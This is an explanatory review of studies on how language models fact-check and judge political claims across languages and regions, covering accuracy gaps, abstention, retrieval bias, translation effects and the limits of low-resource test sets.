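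### Claims that fact-checkers chose

Studies of real misinformation cover more languages, but they compare different claims in each language. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 61,514 fact-checked claims from 2007 to 2024 in 30 languages. They asked five models, all from 2024 or earlier, to label each claim "true", "false" or "no verdict". They counted claims that fact-checkers had rated partly false or misleading as "false".

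The accuracy scores leave out claims on which a model gave no verdict. The last two columns below combine each score with the share of claims that the model left undecided:

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Correct verdicts, as a share of all claims | Wrong verdicts, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% | 25% |
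| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% | 30% |

(The paper also gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy as 62.7%.)

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy and gave the fewest wrong verdicts, but it also gave fewer correct verdicts than GPT-3.5 because it left so many claims undecided. A newsroom that can pass undecided claims to its staff might prefer GPT-4o, but someone with nobody else to ask would often get no help from it.

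In the paper, GPT-3.5's error rate was 49.9% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but only 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. It also varied by topic, from 21.9% on health to 37.1% on the economy and environment. The error rate was 41.2% for claims stated as facts and 21.3% for claims expressed as opinions.

Because these features overlap, Saju and colleagues used a regression to estimate each one's effect while holding the others fixed. The odds of a correct verdict were 0.43 times as high for an Arabic claim as for an English one, 0.50 times as high for an Italian claim and 0.58 times as high for a Polish claim. If GPT-3.5 got 75% of a set of English claims right, its odds of a correct verdict would be 3 to 1. For otherwise similar Arabic claims, the odds would be 1.29 to 1 (3 × 0.43), or about 56% right.

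The odds of a correct verdict were 2.7 times as high for claims expressed as opinions, and they rose by 9.8% with each later year. They were half as high for claims that fact-checkers had rated misleading as for plainly false ones. Whether a claim contained numbers made no significant difference by itself.

Even with these adjustments, the language effects don't measure how well GPT-3.5 understands each language. One German claim was that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and must therefore have come from a laboratory. All five models correctly called it false. One Serbian claim was that the country's agricultural exports in the first months of 2011 were 40% higher than a year earlier. This was true, but GPT-3.5 called it false and GPT-4o gave no verdict. The Serbian claim would be harder in any language, and the regression's broad categories can't fully account for that difference.

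The finding in the paper's title has a similar weakness. All five models were less accurate on "factual" claims than on "opinions" (64.8% and 78.8% for GPT-4o). But GPT-3.5 had sorted the claims into these two types, and it labelled the one about the coronavirus and HIV an opinion. If it tends to label outlandish claims as opinions, the opinions will be easier to judge because more of them are obviously false. The researchers checked 50 of its labels and judged 48 correct, which makes widespread mislabelling less likely but doesn't rule out this tendency.

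Fact-checkers mostly choose false claims to check, so a gap in scores between languages can mainly reflect how readily a model rejects claims in each one. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes an archive of 214,646 fact-checks in which 76.3% of the claims were false and 4.3% were true. Readiness to reject claims may also explain the gap in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), where nearly all the claims were refuted and Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in English and 18% in Romanian.

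Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, reduced this problem by drawing equal numbers of true and false claims in each language where they could. Some languages had too few true claims, so the final set contained 2,967 false claims and 2,033 true ones. It covered 47 languages and drew on the work of 174 fact-checking organisations. The researchers tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and o1-preview. In most tests, they asked a plain question such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language.

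In a comparison of the four languages with the most claims, the models' definite verdicts were less accurate in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by up to 4.3%. The models also gave definite verdicts less often in Portuguese, Hindi and Spanish than in English.

How often a model answers can matter more than a gap of that size. GPT-4 gave a verdict on 27% of the Portuguese claims and was right on 81% of those, while Llama 2 7B gave a verdict on 82% and was right on 63% of those. Out of 100 Portuguese claims, GPT-4 would get about 22 right and 5 wrong, and Llama 2 7B would get about 52 right and 30 wrong.

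### Language or place?

Many claims in Hindi are about India, and many in Portuguese are about Brazil. A model may handle both languages well but still lack the knowledge of local politics needed to judge these claims.

Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, with 1,000 about the Global South. Five models were between 6.2% and 12.1% less accurate on the claims about the South, a bigger drop than any they found between languages. GPT-4o's drop of 3.9% was not statistically significant. But fewer of the claims about the South were probably in English, so language may explain part of these drops.

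In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of region from that of language by using only English. They collected 100 statements from each of six regions, half true and half false, and translated some of the Latin American ones into English. They counted North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, although Asia-Pacific includes many poorer countries.

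On statements from before its training data ended, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 88% accurate for the Global North and 75% for the Global South. It scored 96% for North America and 64% for Africa. The June 2023 version scored 48% for Africa, partly because it answered "unclear" more often, which the researchers counted as wrong.

These differences could come from the choice of statements, but not from a failure to understand another language. The true statements came from leading newspapers in each region, and the false ones from the news agency AFP's fact-checking service. If the American newspaper stories were better known around the world than the African ones, they would be easier to confirm.

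Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested three newer models on an updated version of the dataset between October 2024 and January 2025. The models judged each statement from memory, then with the ability to look things up on Wikipedia, and finally with the article that the statement came from. The table shows accuracy in per cent, again counting "unclear" as wrong:

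| Model | Region | From memory | With Wikipedia | With the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | North | 74.7 | 42.3 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o | South | 55.3 | 23.3 | 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | North | 92.0 | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | South | 77.7 | 34.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | North | 89.0 | 88.3 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | South | 75.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 |

Two of the models appeared much less accurate with Wikipedia, mainly because they answered "unclear" more often. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 184 of the 600 statements from memory and for 396 with Wikipedia. When it gave a verdict, it was right 94% of the time from memory and 97% with Wikipedia. Claude's verdicts were right 92% of the time either way.

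The gap between North and South grew from 14 to 29 points for Claude, grew slightly for Llama, and stayed at 19 points for GPT-4o. The paper's conclusion that Wikipedia widens the gap is therefore based mostly on Claude's results.

One of GPT-4o's searches shows why a general encyclopedia may not help. GPT-4o was checking a statement that Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of rich Africans. It asked for two sections that didn't exist in Wikipedia's article on Putin, then read a section about his public image that mentioned a polling organisation. It correctly answered "false", but the passage it had read seems to have had little to do with the supposed quote.

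The gap almost disappeared when the models were given the source article. But for the false statements, that article was AFP's own fact-check, so the models only had to find the answer in it. The result shows that the models can read a fact-check about Africa as well as one about America, but not that they could find the right article or judge a claim that nobody has checked.

### When place names become a clue

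Fake news classifiers can also learn to associate certain places with the truth. Mandava, P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, compared real and fake news from India and found that names from the Global North appeared much more often in the real articles:

| Word or phrase | Real Indian news | Fake Indian news |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Washington | 3.2% | 0.8% |
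| Europe | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Britain | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The researchers suggest that this comes from the motives for making fake news. An Indian news site may cover an American election because its readers are interested, but few people would pay to run false stories there about an American candidate.

A classifier trained on such data could learn that "Washington" is a sign of real news. Mandava and colleagues trained FNDNet, a small neural network for detecting fake news, on the Indian articles and tested it on a mostly American collection. It labelled 847 of 937 fake articles (90%) as real. When they trained it on the American collection and tested it on the Indian one, it labelled 482 of 937 fake articles (51%) as real.

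This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The two collections also differ in style, sources and subject, which could cause the same errors. The word counts may also be misleading, because if the real Indian articles were longer than the fake ones, almost any word would appear in more of the real ones. A better test would be to replace "Washington" with "New Delhi" in the same article, make the other details match, and check whether changing the place changes the classifier's output.

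### Finding earlier fact-checks

Before investigating a claim, a fact-checker can search for an earlier fact-check of it, which may be in another language. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) studied two parts of this process in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*. In the first part, a search model turns a post and every stored fact-checked claim into lists of numbers, then ranks the claims by how similar their numbers are to the post's. In the second, a language model decides whether a stored claim is relevant to the post.

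Multilingual E5, the better of two search models, put a correct claim first for 38.8% of posts and in the top 20 for 88.5%. Some entries came up far too often. The entry that most often came first was a fragment of computer code that had got into the archive. It came first for 12 of the roughly 1,200 posts and appeared in the top 20 for 159. A link to a Google Drive file came first five times.

Vykopal and colleagues call this retrieval bias and argue that it inflates scores for popular claims. Suppose that a well-known claim about vaccines is the right match for 30 of 100 posts, and the search ranks it first for 60 posts, including those 30. The search is then right on every post that matches the vaccine claim but wrong on the other 30, which needed less common claims. If it gets the remaining 40 posts right, it scores 70%. It would score higher on a test set with more posts that match the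 vaccine claim, even though the search was no better.

The study doesn't measure this inflation, because it counts how often the search returned each claim without separating correct matches from wrong ones. A real claim near the top of the list may simply have been relevant to many posts. The study also doesn't break down the search results by language, so it's unclear whether claims in smaller languages are affected most.

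Filtering the results with a language model can help. Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts with a correct first match to 63.1%, but the share was only 42.8% with Gemma 3 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B made no real difference.

For the second part, the researchers tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of posts and claims in 20 languages. They conclude that most models perform best in English, but their detailed results don't support this. When the instructions were in English and the post and claim shared a language, only Llama 3.1 70B got its highest score on the English pairs. The other five did better in Arabic than in English. The pairs differed between languages, so the Arabic ones may have been easier.

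### Translation, local prompts or local evidence?

The simplest remedy is to translate the claim into English before the model judges it. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), which used fact-checks in 78 languages, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better when asked in English, even if the original claim was in another language. This is consistent with models using their knowledge more effectively in English, as the probe results suggest.

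Translation can also lose the meaning of a claim. One Indonesian claim in the dataset by Saju and colleagues is that the shop chain Alfamart is donating 6,000 coupons to help fight COVID-19. The English version in their paper reads "Alfamart Announces Develop 6000 Coupons", which doesn't mention a donation, so a model given only this version would be checking a different claim.

Even a perfect translation can't give a model local knowledge it lacks. The *Global-Liar* statements were already in English, but when the three newer models answered from memory, they were 14 to 19 points less accurate on statements from the Global South than on those from the Global North.

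Another option is to keep the claim in its original language and write the instructions in that language too. Vykopal and colleagues translated their prompts into each of the 20 languages and had proficient speakers check them. The translated prompts raised macro-F1 by an average of 2.0 points compared with English ones when the prompt described the task, and by 1.2 points when it also included ten worked examples. They lowered it by 1.3 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

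When the prompt contained only a short question, most models did worse with local instructions. Qwen3 14B lost 9.2 points on average and 43.6 points in Burmese, the language harmed most. Dutch and German, which models already handle well and which have far more data than Burmese, tended to gain. Local instructions may still be worth using for a given model and language, but only after a test on labelled examples.

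A large amount of training text doesn't guarantee good results either. Instructions in Chinese lowered the average score of five of the six models, including both Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of the posts were in Chinese, though, so this tested how well the models followed Chinese instructions about texts in other languages.

Local evidence offers the largest gain, because it can supply facts that the model never learned. In tests by Coelho and colleagues, the right article raised all three models' accuracy on statements from the Global South to about 98%. But this only works if someone has written that article and the search finds it. Multilingual E5 ranked a correct claim first for fewer than four posts in ten, and some languages have few fact-checks to find. Evidence from Wikipedia did not work as well as the right article.

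Developers who can access a model's internal numbers have a fourth option. Ahmad and colleagues used 750 pairs of translated claims to work out how the numbers for each language differ from those for English, then shifted and rotated each language's numbers to match the English ones. This closed 75% of the average gap without retraining the model and raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.7%. Llama 3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841.

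This correction requires parallel claims, which are scarce in low-resource languages, and users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves. It also helps only when the model already has the relevant information. For a new claim about a local election, a system would do better to search for evidence in the local language, then give the model that evidence with both the original claim and an English translation, although none of these studies tested that combination.

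## Does the same claim get a different verdict in another language?

A model can make more mistakes in one language than in another without favouring anyone. It can also take a side in that language, for example by accepting more of Moscow's claims when someone asks in Russian. An accuracy score doesn't separate the two. In this invented example, a model judges 200 false claims about the war in Ukraine, half of them flattering each side:

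| Invented example | False pro-Russian claims accepted | False pro-Ukrainian claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| Language X | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 75% |
| Language Y | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 75% |

The model is equally accurate in X and Y, but it leans towards Russia only in Y, where the two acceptance rates differ by 30 points.

Only a comparison of the same claims across languages can show that the language causes such a lean. Saju and colleagues used different claims in each language. With that design, even a fair model could show a 30-point difference if the Russian claims happened to include subtle pro-Russian falsehoods and absurd pro-Ukrainian ones.

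The claims also need to favour one side. Ahmad and colleagues measured only accuracy, and many of their parallel claims were encyclopaedic facts that favour no side. *SWORD* (2026) also measures accuracy. Its 2,500 statements, each written in eight languages, consist of 500 facts from the database Wikidata and four distorted versions of each fact.

### Verdicts on political claims

*In generative AI we trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, came closer to testing for a lean. It asked ChatGPT and Bing Chat about 25 statements on COVID-19, Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ issues. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now long out of date. For each topic, three statements were false, one was true and one was "borderline", meaning partly true but misleading.

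Native speakers translated the statements into Russian and Ukrainian. Each statement appeared without a source and with four sources, such as Russian officials, which made 125 prompts per language for each chatbot. The source usually made no significant difference.

| | English | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, correct | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| Bing Chat, correct | 66% | 70% | 66% |
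| Bing Chat, no answer | almost none | 14% | 10% |

Three statements that went wrong under every source would be enough to cause ChatGPT's 11-point drop between English and Ukrainian. In the researchers' regression, language had no significant effect on the chance of a wrong verdict, but prompts in Russian and Ukrainian were more likely to get no verdict. If the accuracy figures count every prompt, Bing Chat gave wrong verdicts on about 34% of English prompts and 16% of Russian ones.

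The same thing happened when the researchers asked whether each statement was a conspiracy theory. Bing Chat was right on 76% of the English prompts, 36% of the Russian ones and 26% of the Ukrainian ones. But it left 61% of the Russian and 67% of the Ukrainian prompts unanswered. When it did answer, it was right about 92% of the time in Russian and 79% in Ukrainian.

Some of the statements favour one side, such as the false claim that neo-Nazism became Ukraine's state ideology after the Euromaidan protests. But Kuznetsova and colleagues didn't sort the errors by which side they favoured, and five statements about Ukraine would be too few for a reliable comparison. The audit shows that Russian and Ukrainian speakers got fewer answers, but not whether the answers they got were slanted.

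NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) reported larger differences. The company tested ten chatbots from early 2025, including Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 and the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT, on false claims in the news. These are the failure rates for all ten together:

| Russian | Chinese | Spanish | German | English | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 43% | 39% | 34% |

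The unrounded figures are consistent with 300 answers per language, or 30 from each chatbot. If those answers were independent, the 12-point gap between Russian and English would be hard to attribute to chance, but they may not be, because chatbots often make the same mistakes.

NewsGuard's explanation is that the chatbots repeat state media, which dominate the available text in some languages. This is an inference, since the audit measured the chatbots' answers and didn't trace them to training text. The explanation also doesn't account for why the chatbots did worse in Spanish than in English and best in French. NewsGuard sells its source ratings and its data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

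The announcement also gives a single failure rate that combines answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that gave no information. Bing Chat's results show why the two should be counted separately. Even if the chatbots often repeated falsehoods in Russian, that wouldn't prove a pro-Russian bias unless they accepted pro-Russian falsehoods more readily than anti-Russian ones.

#### From favourable views to false claims

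Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Favor Their Home Countries?*, looked for a link between a model's opinions and its verdicts. In March 2025, they asked versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

The evidence for home-country favouritism was mixed. DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. But it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, and among countries it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral, which is French, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did.

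The researchers then told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to view each leader and asked how far they agreed with false or misleading statements. Some statements were flattering, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears, and others were hostile, such as the claim that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. When told to view a leader more favourably, both models agreed more with the flattering falsehoods. They usually agreed less with the hostile ones, but this effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's answers about Xi and Macron barely changed.

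Because the researchers assigned these views, the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek's own higher rating of Xi makes it accept more falsehoods about him, or that it accepts more of them in Chinese. A direct test would present the same false claims in both languages without assigning a rating. It would also need more than one flattering and one hostile statement per leader.

### Opinions that change with the language

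The other multilingual studies measure a model's own views instead of its verdicts. They are better at showing a lean, but the lean may not carry over to fact-checking or stance detection.

#### Language and the developer's country

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the effect of language with that of the country where a model was developed. They used two American models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, all from 2024 or 2025.

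The models wrote letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. Thirty issues concerned China and came from American news, and the other 30 concerned the US and came from Chinese news. Each model received 18,000 prompts in English and the same 18,000 in Chinese. The researchers translated the issues and the prompt templates by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text by its stance on the issue.

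The table gives the share of favourable texts minus the share of critical ones, in percentage points:

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On the China issues, all four models were more favourable in Chinese than in English, by between 17 and 43 points. The two Chinese models were also more favourable than the two American ones, by an average of 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese. Language therefore had a larger effect on these issues than the models' country of origin.

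Lim and Röttger measured how much the mix of labels changed, regardless of direction. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average change was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for the developer's country. Language mattered more for texts about some issues, such as Xi's approach to governance, and the developer's country mattered more for others, such as US influence in Latin America.

The US issues are harder to interpret. In Chinese, the American models became more favourable and the Chinese ones more critical. Some of the American models' shift could come from a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. A favourable text also isn't always favourable to the US, because the issues include China's cooperation with Russia against the US and China's report on American human rights.

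The language result is more reliable than the result for the developer's country because it compares each model with itself across languages. With only two models per country, we can't tell whether nationality or some other difference between the companies is responsible. The main risk to the language result is biased labelling. Gemini's macro-F1 was about 0.8 in both languages, but more of its labelling errors could still have been in the favourable direction in Chinese.

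*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used only English, so language did not vary in its comparison. Seven open models from 2025 and 2026 analysed invented violations of international law, such as war crimes. The researchers then swapped the aggressor and the victim, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the inconsistency between the two analyses from 0 to 15.

Every model was less even-handed with countries in conflict or political tension than with fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The two Qwen3.5 models were especially uneven when China was involved. Across all rival pairs, they rejected the scenario for only one of the countries in 22% and 14% of cases, compared with less than 3% for every other model. MiniMax-M2.7, also from a Chinese developer, showed no comparable increase in unevenness on scenarios about China, so a developer's nationality does not reliably predict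 how a particular model will behave.

#### Supporting the side whose language is used

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5, about 24 disputes and other political issues. They asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. For disputes between countries with different languages, they also asked in both languages, but two models couldn't answer the translated prompts.

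Alali and colleagues report that models tended to support the side whose language the question used. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. The remaining seven models reversed their position between languages in 36.7% of cases, which matches 18 of 49 combinations of model and dispute.

That figure includes reversals in either direction, and some may be noise. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers to the three English wordings of the question. On the war in Ukraine, all seven models supported Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian, but a question that forces a choice of side can't show whether that support was weaker in Russian.

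Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured the strength of that support in September 2026. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war in 112 languages, ten times each. The statements came in opposing pairs, such as one blaming NATO's expansion and one blaming Russian expansionism. For each language,

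balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

A balance of −100 is entirely pro-Ukrainian and +100 entirely pro-Russian. Averaged over the three models, the balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts:

| Ukrainian | Swedish | Russian | Mandarin | Sango |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −70.5 | −53.9 | −45.0 | −42.7 | −27.3 |

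The pairs cancel out a tendency to agree with everything, but a model that understands a language poorly can still look less pro-Ukrainian. Suppose it rates the pro-Ukrainian statements it understands 85 and the pro-Russian ones 15, for a balance of 15 − 85 = −70. If it misses the meaning of half the statements on each side and rates those 50, the averages become 67.5 and 32.5. The balance shrinks to −35, even though its ratings of the statements it understands are the same.

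This could explain the result for Sango, a low-resource language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin ranks that country as the most Russia-leaning of 197, using the average for its official languages, and points to its military ties with Russia. Its other official language, French, must have scored about −49 to produce the country's average of −38. The French score is close to the average for all countries, so the ranking seems to depend on Sango.

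Poor understanding of a language doesn't explain the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, because models have far more Russian than Ukrainian text to learn from. It also doesn't explain why answers in Mandarin were less pro-Ukrainian than answers in Swedish. These comparisons are the best evidence that recent models express different political views in different languages.

Chupilkin also found that the balance correlated positively with the share of people who view Russia favourably (0.57 across 35 countries) and negatively with aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP (−0.71 across 41 donors). Both correlations fit the idea that models absorb the views common in each language, but they don't show how that happens.

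### Where could a lean come from?

#### The text in each language

Lim and Röttger, Alali and colleagues, and Chupilkin all suggest that models learn different views from text in different languages, but none traced an answer to its training data. State media make up a substantial share of web text in some languages, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Chupilkin cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media shifted a model's responses.

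This evidence makes NewsGuard's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between Russian and English failure rates comes from state media. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model with and without state media in one language, then comparing their verdicts on parallel claims.

#### Post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that post-training matters more. They compared the base model with the assistant in seven small open model families, four of them Chinese. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The models chose which country was more justified, and the researchers swapped the countries' names and roles.

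The results are in log-odds, where zero is neutral and positive numbers favour China. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, while the assistant version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Compared with their base models, the assistants from all three Western developers were less favourable to China, and those from three of the four Chinese developers were more favourable.

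Six of the seven moves were in the expected direction, but this could still be chance (p = 0.125). Qwen was the only assistant that ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also concede that the base models might have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out.

The evidence that language amplifies the effect is weaker. Five of the seven assistants became more favourable to China in Chinese, but Qwen became less favourable, with its score falling to 1.92. Mistral favoured France only in French, scoring 0.45 compared with −1.46 in English. However, Mistral gave the two permitted answers only 9% of its probability in English, compared with 60% in French, so the two scores are hard to compare.

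All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language had no effect, all seven would shift in the same direction by chance only about once in 64 times. Two of the models gave unreliable readings, and most of the shifts were small. Still, some of the language effect may exist before post-training, even if post-training does more to decide which country a model favours.

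A fact-checking system that uses English instructions for every claim could still give answers that depend on the claim's language. When Bladon and Bent kept the scenario in English and asked the question in Chinese, Qwen's preference for China fell from 3.09 to 2.40. It fell to 2.52 when they put the scenario in Chinese and asked the question in English.

#### Changes in translation

The translation can also introduce a lean. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and into French in the style of the news agency AFP. Base models continue text in whatever style they are given, so Xinhua-style prose alone might move them towards China. The researchers warn about errors and odd phrasing in machine translation, but the choice of style would matter even if every sentence were accurate.

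Alali and colleagues used machine-translated prompts, and at least one changed meaning in Russian. The English prompt asked which side "is justified" in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian version keeps that meaning, but the Russian one asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict, so a model could answer differently in Russian because it was asked a different question.

Native speakers can catch such mistakes by comparing each version with the original, if they check both tone and meaning. Even a faithful translation can have a recognisable style that affects the model. Researchers could therefore commission several independent translations of each claim and measure how often the verdict changes between two versions in the same language. That rate would be a baseline for how much verdicts might differ between languages because of translation alone.

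## How far can bias be tested in low-resource languages?

Every bias test needs texts in the language being tested, and most also need labels from people who speak it well. Both are scarce in low-resource languages. Researchers can detect very large biases in these languages, but the existing datasets are usually too small to detect a gap of ten percentage points.

### Which languages have test sets?

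Li and colleagues, who made SCRum-9, list only three earlier datasets that cover several languages and label people's stance towards rumours or misinformation:

| Dataset | Languages | Texts | Fact-checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME (2016) | English, German | 5,800 | 5 |
| Stanceosaurus (2022) | English, Hindi, Arabic | 28,000 | 250 |
| Stanceosaurus 2.0 (2024) | Russian, Spanish | 3,900 | 41 |
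| SCRum-9 (2026) | Czech, English, French, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | 7,516 | 2,156 |

Together, the four datasets cover ten languages, none of them native to sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia.

Even a major language can be hard to cover. When building *Stanceosaurus 2.0*, Lavrouk, Ligon and colleagues (2024) knew of no reliable fact-checking site in Russian. They took 13 of their 18 Russian claims from EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project, and the other five from Western media. The Russian part therefore covers falsehoods that Western organisations chose to investigate, so it is a poor test of whether a model favours one side in the war in Ukraine. Only one person labelled the Spanish tweets, so nobody knows how often a second Spanish speaker would have disagreed.

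Lavrouk and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a small 2018 model, on 20,707 English tweets and tested it in Russian and Spanish. Its macro-F1 was around 43 in both, close to the 45 in Hindi and 43 in Arabic from the original Stanceosaurus study. The English score was 53 but came from an English-only version of BERT, so the difference of about ten points reflects the change of model as well as language.

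More languages have datasets of opinions on politics or social issues. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (2024) lists datasets that pair Catalan with Spanish, English with Hindi, and German with French. *DimStance* (2026) is a newer multilingual collection.

Researchers have mostly labelled text in African languages for things other than stance. In *AfriSenti* (2023), native speakers labelled the sentiment of more than 110,000 tweets in 14 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá. Sentiment labels can't substitute for stance labels, but a team could add targets and stance labels to the tweets. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Stance Detection for the Zulu language* (2022) combined training data from several languages because there was too little in Zulu.

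According to *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), mC4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models, has about 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili, 200 million of Hausa, 90 million of Igbo and none of Luganda or Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the languages in SCRum-9 have far more text than these. Li and colleagues call their nine languages "relatively high-resource", so problems with testing in Czech or Polish are likely to be worse in Igbo.

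### What SCRum-9 contains

Li and colleagues started with 30,022 posts on X that fact-checkers had linked to a claim, and 352,120 direct replies to them. They kept only posts with at least 25 replies, and for most languages they also restricted the topics. Two native speakers then labelled each reply as confirming, rejecting, questioning or merely commenting on the original post, and a third joined when they disagreed.

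The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a second choice of label when it was 3 or lower. They gave a second choice for 26% of their 18,280 annotations. They had qualified by labelling 60 practice examples, all in English, which tests whether someone understands the four labels but not whether they apply them consistently in Hindi or Czech.

| Language | Replies | "Questioning" replies | Agreement between annotators |
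|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 780 | 36 | 61% |
| English | 1,064 | 43 | 59% |
| French | 693 | 34 | 62% |
| German | 688 | 53 | 40% |
| Hindi | 966 | 40 | 52% |
| Polish | 683 | 30 | 54% |
| Portuguese | 978 | 37 | 58% |
| Russian | 446 | 29 | 55% |
| Spanish | 1,218 | 45 | 57% |

The German agreement figure is very low, given that two people picking German labels at random, in the proportions of the final dataset, would agree about 32% of the time. It may be low partly because the calculation includes the third annotators, who saw only disputed replies. An earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues also reports only three annotators for German, compared with 16 for Czech, so the figure could reflect those three people more than the language.

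Unreliable labels alone can create a gap in measured accuracy between languages. Suppose a model labels every reply correctly, but the official label is wrong for 10% of replies in one language and 25% in another. The model will score 90% in the first language and 75% in the second.

#### How the models scored

Li and colleagues tested five small open models from 2023 and 2024, giving them instructions in English and the posts in their original language. They used a weighted score that counts confirming and rejecting most heavily. For each label, with true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) as before,

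F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP),

which penalises a missed reply four times as much as a false alarm. The overall score is 0.40 × F2 for confirming, plus 0.40 × F2 for rejecting, 0.15 × F2 for questioning and 0.05 × F2 for commenting.

| Model | English | Best other language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 0.59 (Spanish) | 0.48 (Hindi) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.47 (Portuguese) | 0.33 (Hindi) |
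| DeepSeek 7B | 0.44 | 0.42 (Spanish) | 0.29 (Polish) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.33 (French) | 0.21 (German) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.32 (Portuguese) | 0.22 (Polish) |

Four of the five did best in English. But the size of the gap depends on how the score treats ambiguous replies. Li and colleagues also calculated scores that accept either the annotators' first or second choice, and these change the comparison for Gemma:

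| Gemma 2 9B | English | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Either choice | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The gap between English and German shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03, while the gap between English and Hindi grows from 0.09 to 0.14. German rises from seventh to fourth among the nine languages. Much of Gemma's apparent weakness in German therefore came from replies that people were also unsure about, but those replies don't explain its weakness in Hindi.

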